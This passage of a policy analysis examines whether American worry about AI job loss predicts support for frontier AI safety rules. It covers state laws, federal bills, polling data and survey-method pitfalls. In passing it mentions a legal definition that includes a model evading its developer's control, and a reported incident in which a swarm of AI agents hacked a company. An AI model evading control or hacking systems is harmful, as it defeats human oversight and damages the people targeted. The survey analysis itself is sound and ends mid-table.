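# Whether public fear of job loss translates into support for frontier AI safety rules

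## Two worries, three kinds of rule, and what a survey can show about the link

American polls on artificial intelligence (AI) regularly find one large majority that expects AI to eliminate jobs and another that favors safety rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Fear of job loss may lead people to support these rules because they want the government to rein the technology in. If so, growing anxiety about work will build support for laws meant to prevent much rarer and larger disasters. But people worried about their jobs may instead demand retraining or unemployment pay, without increasing their support for those laws.

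The first frontier safety law in the United States was California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes much the same core in all three states' laws: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has bills before it but has so far done little.

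### Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe

Job worry means concern that AI will reduce employment. Personal job worry is about one's own livelihood, and national job worry is about employment across the country. A retired teacher can worry about the country's jobs without having one of her own to lose. An illustrator who is losing clients may worry only about his own work and expect the economy as a whole to do fine. Political scientists call the national outlook sociotropic because it rests on what a person expects to happen to society.

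The two don't always go together in real data either. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) reports that young adults worry more than older Americans that AI will replace jobs they depend on, but are also more likely to believe that AI will bring economic gains for everyone.

Pollsters often ask people for a forecast about jobs, which is related to worry but not the same. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults whether AI would increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs available in the country, and 65% said decrease. An employer who cannot fill her vacancies might expect fewer jobs and welcome it. Most people who expect fewer jobs are presumably unhappy about it, but the question doesn't measure how unhappy they are, which is what matters for politics.

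Catastrophic-risk worry is concern that advanced AI could escape human control, enable mass harm or threaten human survival. Unlike job loss, which happens when AI works well and employers buy it, a catastrophe would happen because somebody misuses a model, or because a model does things that its developer never wanted and cannot stop. Someone can fear both, but a measure against one may do nothing about the other.

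### Testing, licensing and pauses

Frontier safety rules are legal requirements meant to prevent severe harm from frontier models, and there are three main kinds. Mandatory testing or standards let a developer build and release any model as long as it checks the model for dangers, follows set procedures or reports what it finds. Licensing is stricter and requires official permission before a developer trains or releases a model. A pause halts the development of more powerful models, usually until some safety condition is met.

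California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, belongs with testing and standards, at the mild end. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA legislation database, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what they do about it, as well as a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. But the developers set their own thresholds, and no official has to approve a model before its release.

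New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 aligned it with California's law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The state opened a registration portal in November 2026. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

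New York's disclosure rule resembles licensing but only creates a register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and nothing in the section lets an official turn a developer away because its model is dangerous. A poll respondent who says that companies should need a license for powerful AI is asking for considerably more than this.

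Examples of licensing in the strict sense have to come from proposals. In September 2026 three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of models it judged unsafe. This power would be a veto and not quite a permit requirement, though the practical difference may be small. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that the negotiators had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold.

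A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the federal government license independent organizations to verify what the largest developers do, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The word "license" can mislead here because it applies to these auditors, not to the models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to House committees on July 23, 2026.

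The clearest example of a pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly defined as AI that surpasses human thinking in all areas, and would halt other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It also includes licensing. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

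None of these rules is meant to protect jobs. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A model that shuts down when told to and refuses to discuss nerve agents could draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer and put half the junior lawyers in California out of work without meeting any of these criteria. A licensing office that applied the same criteria would have no grounds to refuse it.

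A pause could appeal to people worried about jobs even when its sponsors give other reasons for it. The sponsors' stated reasons for the superintelligence bill, in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, are loss of control, hacking and new bioweapons. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, lists no measures on employment. But their definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such a system could do most office work, so halting its development would delay some job losses. A person who cares only about jobs therefore has a self-interested reason to back a pause and hardly any reason to back a testing rule. If job worry drives support for frontier safety rules, it should matter more for pauses than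 for tests.

The one real exception is a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to stop the construction of new data centers until national safeguards protected workers and consumers (PBS News, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists rules on job displacement among the conditions for lifting the freeze. The bill would slow developers down because they need data centers to train frontier models, but it regulates construction rather than the models themselves.

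### Four things "translates into" could mean

The claim that worry about job loss translates into support for frontier AI safety rules can mean four things, and people who make it seldom say which one they mean.

- Overlap: the same people hold both views.
- Prediction: people with more job worry are more likely to back the rules than otherwise similar people with less, once one holds their other attitudes constant.
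- Causation: if something raises a person's job worry, her support for the rules goes up.
- Action: people with job worry do something about the rules, such as voting on them, giving money or calling a representative.

A cross-tabulation, which splits the answers to one question by the answers to another, is enough to show that two attitudes overlap. Showing that one predicts the other takes a statistical model that also includes people's other attitudes, and party is an obvious one to include. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but 84% of the Democrats wanted government regulation of AI in 2023, compared with 68% of the Republicans. The respondents were officials,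 and the survey is old for this subject, but it does show people with similar expectations drawing different conclusions about what the government should do.

Causation is harder to establish, because support for regulation could increase worry about jobs, rather than the reverse. Someone who already wants to regulate technology companies may adopt job loss as another argument for it. Researchers usually address this with an experiment in which they give a randomly chosen half of their respondents something that raises job worry, then compare the two halves' support. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether people would act on their support, since someone can agree with a rule in every survey and never think about it otherwise. Whether an opinion affects how someone votes depends a lot on salience, the political science term for how important people think an issue is compared with other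 issues.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. Overlap can be large without any causation, and an experiment can raise support among people who then do nothing. The group that would matter most politically is a shared constituency of people who worry about job loss, back frontier safety rules and would give those rules some political weight.

### What two majorities leave open

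Most published polls give only toplines, the share of the whole sample that picks each answer to one question. Suppose that a share *p* of the public holds one view and a share *q* holds another. The share that holds both cannot exceed the smaller of the two. It also cannot fall below *p* + *q* − 1, or below zero if that sum is negative:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ share holding both ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

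*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, October 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 80% of American adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and about 80% wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In a group of 100 people with those percentages, between 60 and 80 would hold both views. Only 20 people lack the first view, so at least 60 of the 80 who hold the second must also hold the first, and all 80 do if the same people hold both. If the two views were unrelated, 80% of the 80, or 64 people, would hold both.

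So a majority holds both views, whatever the cross-tabulation looks like. But that doesn't show that people who hold one view are more likely to hold the other. If the overlap were 60%, only 75% of those who want to protect workers would also want to prioritize human control, compared with 100% of everyone else.

The guaranteed majority can also disappear when a third condition is added, as in the definition of a shared constituency. For three views, the minimum overlap is *p* + *q* + *r* − 2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose that 80% of the public hold each of the first two views and 35% would let frontier safety rules affect their vote. The share who meet all three conditions could then be anywhere from zero to 35%.

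Suppose 70% of the public worry about jobs and 86% support a safety rule. These totals alone don't show how the two views are related, because every row of this table, which counts people out of 100, fits both.

| Invented case | Supporters among the 70 worried | Supporters among the 30 unworried | Support rate, worried and unworried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest positive link | 70 | 16 | 100% and 53% |
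| No link | 60 | 26 | 86% and 86% |
| Strongest negative link | 56 | 30 | 80% and 100% |

A newspaper that reported only the 70% and the 86% would print the same story in all three cases, even though everyone who opposes the rule in the last case worries about jobs.

Even when the cross-tabulation is available, near-universal support makes a link hard to detect because it leaves little room for groups to differ. If 50% of this public backed the rule, the gap between the worried and the unworried could reach 71 points in either direction. At 98% support, the worried could lead by at most 7 points. A small gap on a very popular rule is therefore weak evidence that job worry doesn't matter. Comparing rates of opposition often helps. Suppose seven of the 14 opponents in the invented case are worried and seven are not. Support is then 90% among the worried and 77% among the unworried, which looks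 like broad consensus. But opposition is 10% in one group and 23% in the other, so the unworried are more than twice as likely to object. Experiments face the same ceiling, since extra worry can add at most 14 points of support when 86% already back a rule.

A gap in support between worried and unworried people may have a cause other than job worry. Suppose half of the same invented public is uneasy about AI in general and the other half is relaxed about it. Among the uneasy, 90% worry about jobs and 96% back the rule; among the relaxed, 50% worry and 76% back it. Within each half, worry and support are unrelated. The totals are still 70% and 86%, as before, yet 89% of the worried back the rule and only 79% of the unworried do. General unease produces the whole ten-point gap. The prediction claim therefore requires holding other attitudes constant, which a simple cross-tabulation does not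 do. Chance also matters, because the margin of error on a gap like this one is about five points in a simple random sample of 1,000 people.

### How polls inflate support

There are reasons not to take these toplines at face value, and the most familiar is question wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people will say they oppose being careful. A month later, Fox News asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, about right or too slowly, and six in ten said too quickly while three in ten said about right. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the later question was about use rather than development. But the later question also offered a middle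 option that people who are fairly comfortable with AI could choose, and the earlier one didn't.

Policy questions can also be worded as if the policy will work. In one item, Hatz and colleagues asked local officials about regulation that ensures that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 72% thought it would be beneficial. An official who doubts that regulation can ensure this, or who wonders what it would cost, has no good way to say so. Support might be much lower if the question stated a cost.

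Some respondents also agree with most statements that an interviewer reads out, from politeness or because it is quicker than thinking. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous. The share who would have agreed that such products make them feel at ease is unknown, and the two figures might well add up to more than 100%. But the habit of agreeing has limits. The local officials also answered in an agree-or-disagree format, and only 24% of them endorsed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while 58% rejected it.

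Sponsors also bias polls, since they choose the questions and often which results to publish. A group that campaigns for a rule can describe the dangers before asking about the rule, or leave out the objections. The answer options matter just as much. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. Without the two electricity options, job loss might have come first even if no one's opinion had changed.

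The habit of agreeing with survey statements can make both majorities look bigger than they are. The more serious problem here is that it can also create a false link between worry and support. In the earlier example, 70% of the public is worried and 86% is in favor. If one respondent in five agrees with whatever the interviewer reads out, those people count as both worried and supportive. Even if the two views are unrelated among everyone else, support will be five points higher among the worried than among the unworried. A pollster can largely prevent this by asking respondents to choose between two opposing statements, instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one, on at least one of the two subjects.

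## How many people fear for jobs, and how many back each kind of rule

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers aren't worried about losing their own to it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between March 19 and 23, 70% thought advances in AI would probably lead to fewer job opportunities, 7% expected more, and 18% thought AI wouldn't make much difference. Among the 800 respondents with jobs, 10% were very concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, another 20% were somewhat concerned, and 48% were not concerned at all.

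### National and personal job worry

Other pollsters' national figures run from 58% to 79%, depending on the question. In a May 2026 CBS News poll, 65% expected fewer jobs, 18% expected more and 17% expected no effect. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll, 79% thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026).

The lowest figure, 58%, comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Annenberg asked whether AI's impact on employment and jobs over ten years would be positive or negative. In the whole sample, 58% expected a negative impact, including 32% who expected a very negative one, and 23% chose a middle answer. Because Annenberg asked people to judge the impact, not just to predict the number of jobs, 58% is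 probably the best estimate of how many people think AI will be bad for employment.

Annenberg found more personal job worry than Quinnipiac did. In February and March 2026, it asked 1,330 adults how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Twenty-nine percent were worried, 41% were not, and 30% weren't working. About 41% of people with jobs were therefore worried, compared with 30% in Quinnipiac's poll at almost the same time. The mention of hours may explain part of the difference, since workers can lose hours without their jobs becoming obsolete. In both polls, a minority of workers were worried, and the share of voters is smaller still because many are retired. Only 8% of people aged 65 and over were worried.

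Worry about jobs has grown. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in 2026, and the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%. The national change is smaller in Gallup's longer series, with 75% expecting fewer jobs in the years before 2025, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. The rise was larger among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in a single year.

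It isn't clear whether people have become gloomier about work in particular or about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, almost the same as the 50% a year earlier. But Gallup and Quinnipiac both recorded a clear rise in the share who think AI does, or will do, more harm than good.

The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI also rose between the two polls, though by less, from 69% to 74%. If the 14-point rise in job pessimism had caused all of this 5-point rise, each person who turned pessimistic would have become about 36 percentage points more likely to want more regulation. That would be a very large effect, and other events in AI that year could account for the whole rise.

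### Safety standards and testing

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. But only 54% said the US government should make the rules for private companies, and 53% wanted the companies to agree on a shared set themselves. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

Quinnipiac also found the highest recent support for a specific requirement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a poll of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, 2026, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Recent events may have raised support. In July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and the head of Anthropic had since promised to slow the development of its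 most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

Support was lower in June, before the hack, when the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger oversight of AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 71% supported a bill to require safety tests before the release of the most powerful systems, 13% opposed it, and 16% weren't sure. The earlier date is one possible reason for the 15-point difference from Quinnipiac's figure. Another is that the institute's respondents first read an argument on each side, including the objection that the bill would give the government too much control. Fewer respondents, 59%, supported a program in which government experts test models for national security risks.

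Many of the institute's other questions were forced choices between two policies, with a "not sure" option. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security measures to no regulation by 78% to 8%. This is the institute's most striking result but probably its least informative, because one option left AI developers with no additional rules, while the other came with a promise to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control.

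Two questions with narrower margins are more relevant to actual laws, and on each, about six in ten of the voters surveyed wanted something stricter than what they have. They preferred required government review of new models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and standards set by the government to standards set by companies by 62% to 24%. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, so in this respect it is closer to company-set standards. The agreement that President Trump announced with AI executives in late September 2026 relies on voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, so it resembles the voluntary review option.

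### Slower development

In the same week as Quinnipiac's September poll, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for February, so the summer's alarming news seems to have made little difference to this opinion.

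Quinnipiac instead asked what AI companies should do, and offered four answers. Thirty percent said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points more than the share who answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll. AP-NORC asked about the current pace and gave no reason to change it, whereas Quinnipiac's strictest answer gave safety as the reason to stop. Some people who find the current pace about right may still accept a delay for safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September 2026, also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

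People can want slower AI development without supporting a rule to slow it. They might want companies to slow down voluntarily, or feel that development is too fast without wanting Congress to act. Legislators who wanted to slow the companies down would still have to choose a means, and polls about pace don't measure which one the public would accept.

### Licensing

Pollsters rarely ask about licensing in the strict sense. They usually come closest by comparing AI with medicines, which American companies cannot sell without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* describes a 2023 Monmouth University poll in which 55% favored a federal agency regulating the use of AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. The question was about approval, but it is now mainly of historical interest because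 only 60% of respondents had heard of products like ChatGPT.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute used the same comparison, telling respondents that some officials wanted a safety review for the most advanced models similar to the one for new drugs. Respondents preferred a formal review before wide release to a light-touch approach, in which the government mostly steps in after something has gone wrong, by 68% to 20%. But the institute didn't tell them what would happen to a model that failed the review. Those who know how drug approval works may have assumed that the government could refuse to approve the model, while others may have expected the review to produce only a report.

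Support for something like licensing was 68%, close to the 71% who backed the testing bill. This could mean that going from mandatory testing to licensing loses almost no support, but it is at least as likely that respondents saw no difference between the two. A good question would say that an official could forbid the release of a finished model, and would give the main objection to that. The lack of polling on this power matters because the bill that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would create it.

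### Pauses

Support for a pause ranges from about a fifth to about four fifths of the public, and both figures come from the same survey.

Two of the figures in between come from groups with an interest in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the institute released polling from this survey alongside a public statement it had organized calling for a ban on superintelligence. The other figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm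 that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill. More than two thirds agreed with it, Common Dreams reports.

| What respondents could support | What else they could choose | Share in favor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Disagree | 82% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| The Sanders–Casar proposal: a ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI | Disagree | More than two thirds | Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 |
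| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Oppose | 64% | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
| Stopping powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Slowing down, or two other answers | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety measures | 21% | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |

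The two rows with the temporary ban are the most useful because both cover the same ban and the same respondents. The ban would make it illegal to build more powerful systems until research had shown them to be safe. It was chosen by 63% of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. So about two thirds of the apparent support for the ban disappeared once people could choose a milder rule. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the 63% more as a rejection of having no rules than as a demand for prohibition. Its respondents' support for keeping new data centers out of their community similarly fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated data centers to regulated ones.

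A majority generally supports a pause when the only other option is to reject it, but support falls to between a fifth and a third when respondents can also choose a milder restriction. Quinnipiac's 30% fits this pattern, since its respondents could choose a slowdown.

Support also depends on the kind of AI. The 82% agreed to a limit on machines smarter than humans, which sound more frightening than whatever comes after the current models. The Future of Life Institute found a similar but smaller difference between superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals. For superhuman AI, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, the figures were 17% and 40%.

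Respondents to that survey also supported several approaches that are hard to combine. Seventy-three percent backed slow, heavily regulated development and 64% backed an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have backed both, although development cannot be both slow and paused. The full results, in Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show more total support for regulating AI like software than for the pause. Many respondents probably approved of any proposal that sounded like supervision.

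The same survey has a rare question that connects job loss directly to halting AI. Sixty-one percent said that mass unemployment was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, nearly as many as the 64% who said so of systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways. Six risks scored between 59% and 64%, so the public apparently considers unemployment comparable to the dangers that frontier safety rules address. But respondents could endorse every reason on the list, and 70% thought that faster economic growth was a good reason to go ahead. The answers therefore show that people accept job loss as an argument against advanced AI, but not that it decides the matter for them.

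The toplines also imply that most people who expect AI to cost jobs would not choose a pause if they could have a slowdown. Suppose that 70% of the public still expected fewer jobs in September, as in March, and that this group included everyone who chose to stop AI development. Then 30 of every 70 people who expected fewer jobs, or 43%, would have chosen the stop. The true share is probably lower, because some people who want a stop surely don't expect job losses.

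### What happens when a rule has a price

Quinnipiac's question on safety standards did include a drawback, slower AI development, and 86% still supported the standards. But this is a weak test of whether people would accept a tradeoff for safety, because 77% of the public want AI development slowed or stopped, so most respondents would have seen the slowdown as a benefit.

Support for strict regulation was lower in polls that mentioned more serious drawbacks, such as less innovation or losing ground to China. In August 2026, 59% of Americans said that AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Support was lower still in a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters by Napolitan News Service (2026). Forty-three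 percent thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation, while 33% thought it riskier to impose strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Almost a quarter weren't sure.

The mention of China alone doesn't explain this drop, since the Fox News question on which eight in ten voters chose caution mentioned it too. But Fox News presented staying ahead of China as the reason to go fast, and didn't say that being careful would mean losing. Napolitan told voters that strict regulation might mean losing to China. It also asked about "strict government regulations" rather than a careful approach, and that wording alone would put some people off.

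In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% of Americans thought it important to stay ahead of China, and 81% thought safety should come before innovation. Claims Journal points out that these answers don't show which of the two goals, staying ahead of China or safety, people would put first. When opponents of frontier safety rules bring up China, support for the rules probably stays well above opposition but no longer looks like a consensus. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions, 55% were in favor and 26% against.

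None of these questions mentions a drawback that a household would notice. The Future of Life Institute found that 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, so a pause that delayed new treatments might lose much of its support. The institute didn't ask respondents about this trade-off.

### Whose polls to believe

The format of the question predicts poll results better than the sponsor does. Polls by groups that want stricter rules don't always show more support for them. On testing and standards, the AI Policy Institute found 71% support, while Quinnipiac, a university pollster with no evident stake, found 86%. On pauses, the Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress both found about twice Quinnipiac's 30%, but the AI Policy Institute found the lowest support of all.

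The sponsors still aren't neutral, since they choose the format. Before asking about superhuman AI, the Future of Life Institute told respondents that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, though the institute added that supporters expect enormous benefits. The AI Policy Institute argues in its report that voters want safe deployment rather than a ban, so low support for a ban suits its conclusion, just as high support would suit the Future of Life Institute.

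The AI Policy Institute's sample is another reason for caution because it came from online panels that anyone can join, whereas AP-NORC and Annenberg recruit by random selection. Among the institute's respondents, concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC, by contrast, found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. The questions aren't identical, but the reversal is large enough to make the institute's figures for separate age groups doubtful. Its comparisons between question wordings are more reliable because the same people answered both versions.

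### Party differences

The AI Policy Institute stresses how little the parties differ. When the alternative was no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported mandatory safety measures, and 72% of each party supported the bill on testing before release. The institute reports that the widest partisan gap in its study was 11 points, on export controls on AI technology.

Its own detailed results contradict this. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans prefer a safety review like the one for new drugs, a 12-point gap. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, a 17-point gap. With around 350 respondents in each party, the 12-point gap could be partly chance, but the 17-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Both parties favor testing, and the gap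 between them widens as the rules get stricter, though most Republicans still chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on broader questions. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Annenberg found the same 22-point gap on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government has done too little to regulate AI. Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on employment, by 66% to 50%. Party could therefore be one cause of any gap in support between people who worry about jobs and people who don't.

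## Whether the people who fear for jobs are the people who back the rules

Pollsters rarely publish results that break down support for testing, licensing, a slowdown or a pause by job worry. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) splits answers by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age. The Annenberg Public Policy Center splits its answers by party, age and AI use. In spring 2026, Annenberg asked the same 1,330 adults about both personal job worry and regulation, so it has the data to break down support for regulation by job worry.

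Most of the evidence is indirect because it comes from surveys with approximate measures of job worry or support for frontier safety rules, but seldom both.

### The closest direct tests

The closest thing to a direct test is *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a study of German support for legal rules on AI in general. It uses a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the polling firm Forsa conducted for the German government in June 2023. Respondents said whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether they saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. Those who saw a risk explained why in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into five themes, including one on job loss and dehumanized work and another on loss of control.

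They then fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between variables. Each variable depends directly only on those with arrows pointing to it, and once these are known, variables further back add no information about it. A program searched for the diagram that best fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows were stable.

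Cremaschi and colleagues describe only voting intention and opinion of the European Union's planned AI rules as direct predictors of support for legal requirements among people who saw a risk in AI. They don't describe fear of job loss as one. Mentioning jobs helped predict which other risks a person mentioned, but it apparently added nothing to a prediction of whether that person wanted AI laws.

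This is weak evidence against the idea that job worry predicts support. Ninety percent of the full sample wanted legal requirements, so there was little disagreement for job worry to explain. The measure of job worry was also crude, because someone who feared for her job but chose to talk about fake videos was counted as not having mentioned jobs. And the search drops links that are too weak to justify the extra complexity, so a missing arrow doesn't prove there is no link.

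The answers about losing control of AI show how much the 90% matters. In the full sample, fear that AI would become uncontrollable had no direct link to support for legal requirements either. But 48% of those who strongly agreed that they had this fear thought the EU's rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. So the fear was clearly related to how strict people wanted the rules to be, but hardly related to whether they wanted any. The same could easily be true of job worry. Anyone could check this using the individual answers, which are public at GESIS, a German social science archive.

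*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, asked people to rate on seven-point scales how concerned they were that AI threatened their job and how far they supported or opposed further AI development. Comparing the two answers could provide a similar test. It would come closer than the German data to measuring support for a slowdown, though people can oppose AI development without supporting a law against it.

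The pollster HarrisX and Merit America, a job-training nonprofit, surveyed workers earning less than $50,000 a year. According to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 49% thought they could lose their jobs to AI, and 70% would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. At least 21% of these workers would therefore stop such AI without saying that they could lose their own jobs to it, so personal job worry isn't necessary for wanting to stop AI. But the question described the AI as a threat to jobs, and the workers might have answered differently about a pause for safety.

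### Pessimism about AI in general

The Annenberg Public Policy Center published one table from its spring survey that breaks down answers about regulation by the impact people expected AI to have on the United States over the next ten years.

| Expected impact of AI on the country | Government has done too little to regulate AI | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 43% | 53% | 4% |
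| Somewhat positive | 47% | 46% | 8% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% | 36% | 6% |
| Somewhat negative | 79% | 14% | 6% |
| Very negative | 83% | 5% | 12% |

People who think badly of AI are much more likely to want the government to do more about it. The difference between the top and bottom rows is 40 points, compared with 24 points between Democrats and Republicans in the same survey. But the most pessimistic group also had the largest share who said the government had done too much, at 12%. Some of these people may distrust the government as well as AI, but that is only about 35 of the group's 292 respondents.

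Expecting AI to be bad for the country isn't the same as worrying about jobs, although the two surely overlap. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the summer about specific areas of life, 69% expected a negative impact on privacy and data security and 61% on children's safety online, compared with 58% on employment. A parent who worries about what chatbots tell her children, but not about jobs, could be in the bottom row of the table.

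Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, studied rules much closer to frontier safety rules, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. They measured support for a slowdown by averaging agreement with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development, after reverse-scoring the one that opposed such regulation. They measured support for bans by averaging agreement with three other statements, which called for a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centers large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentient AI.

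The researchers measured perceived risk with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The table shows how each attitude was related to support, holding constant the other attitudes and age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI. A coefficient of 0.49 means that if one of two otherwise similar people scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk, that person's support would be 0.49 standard deviations higher.

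| Attitude | Support for a slowdown | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
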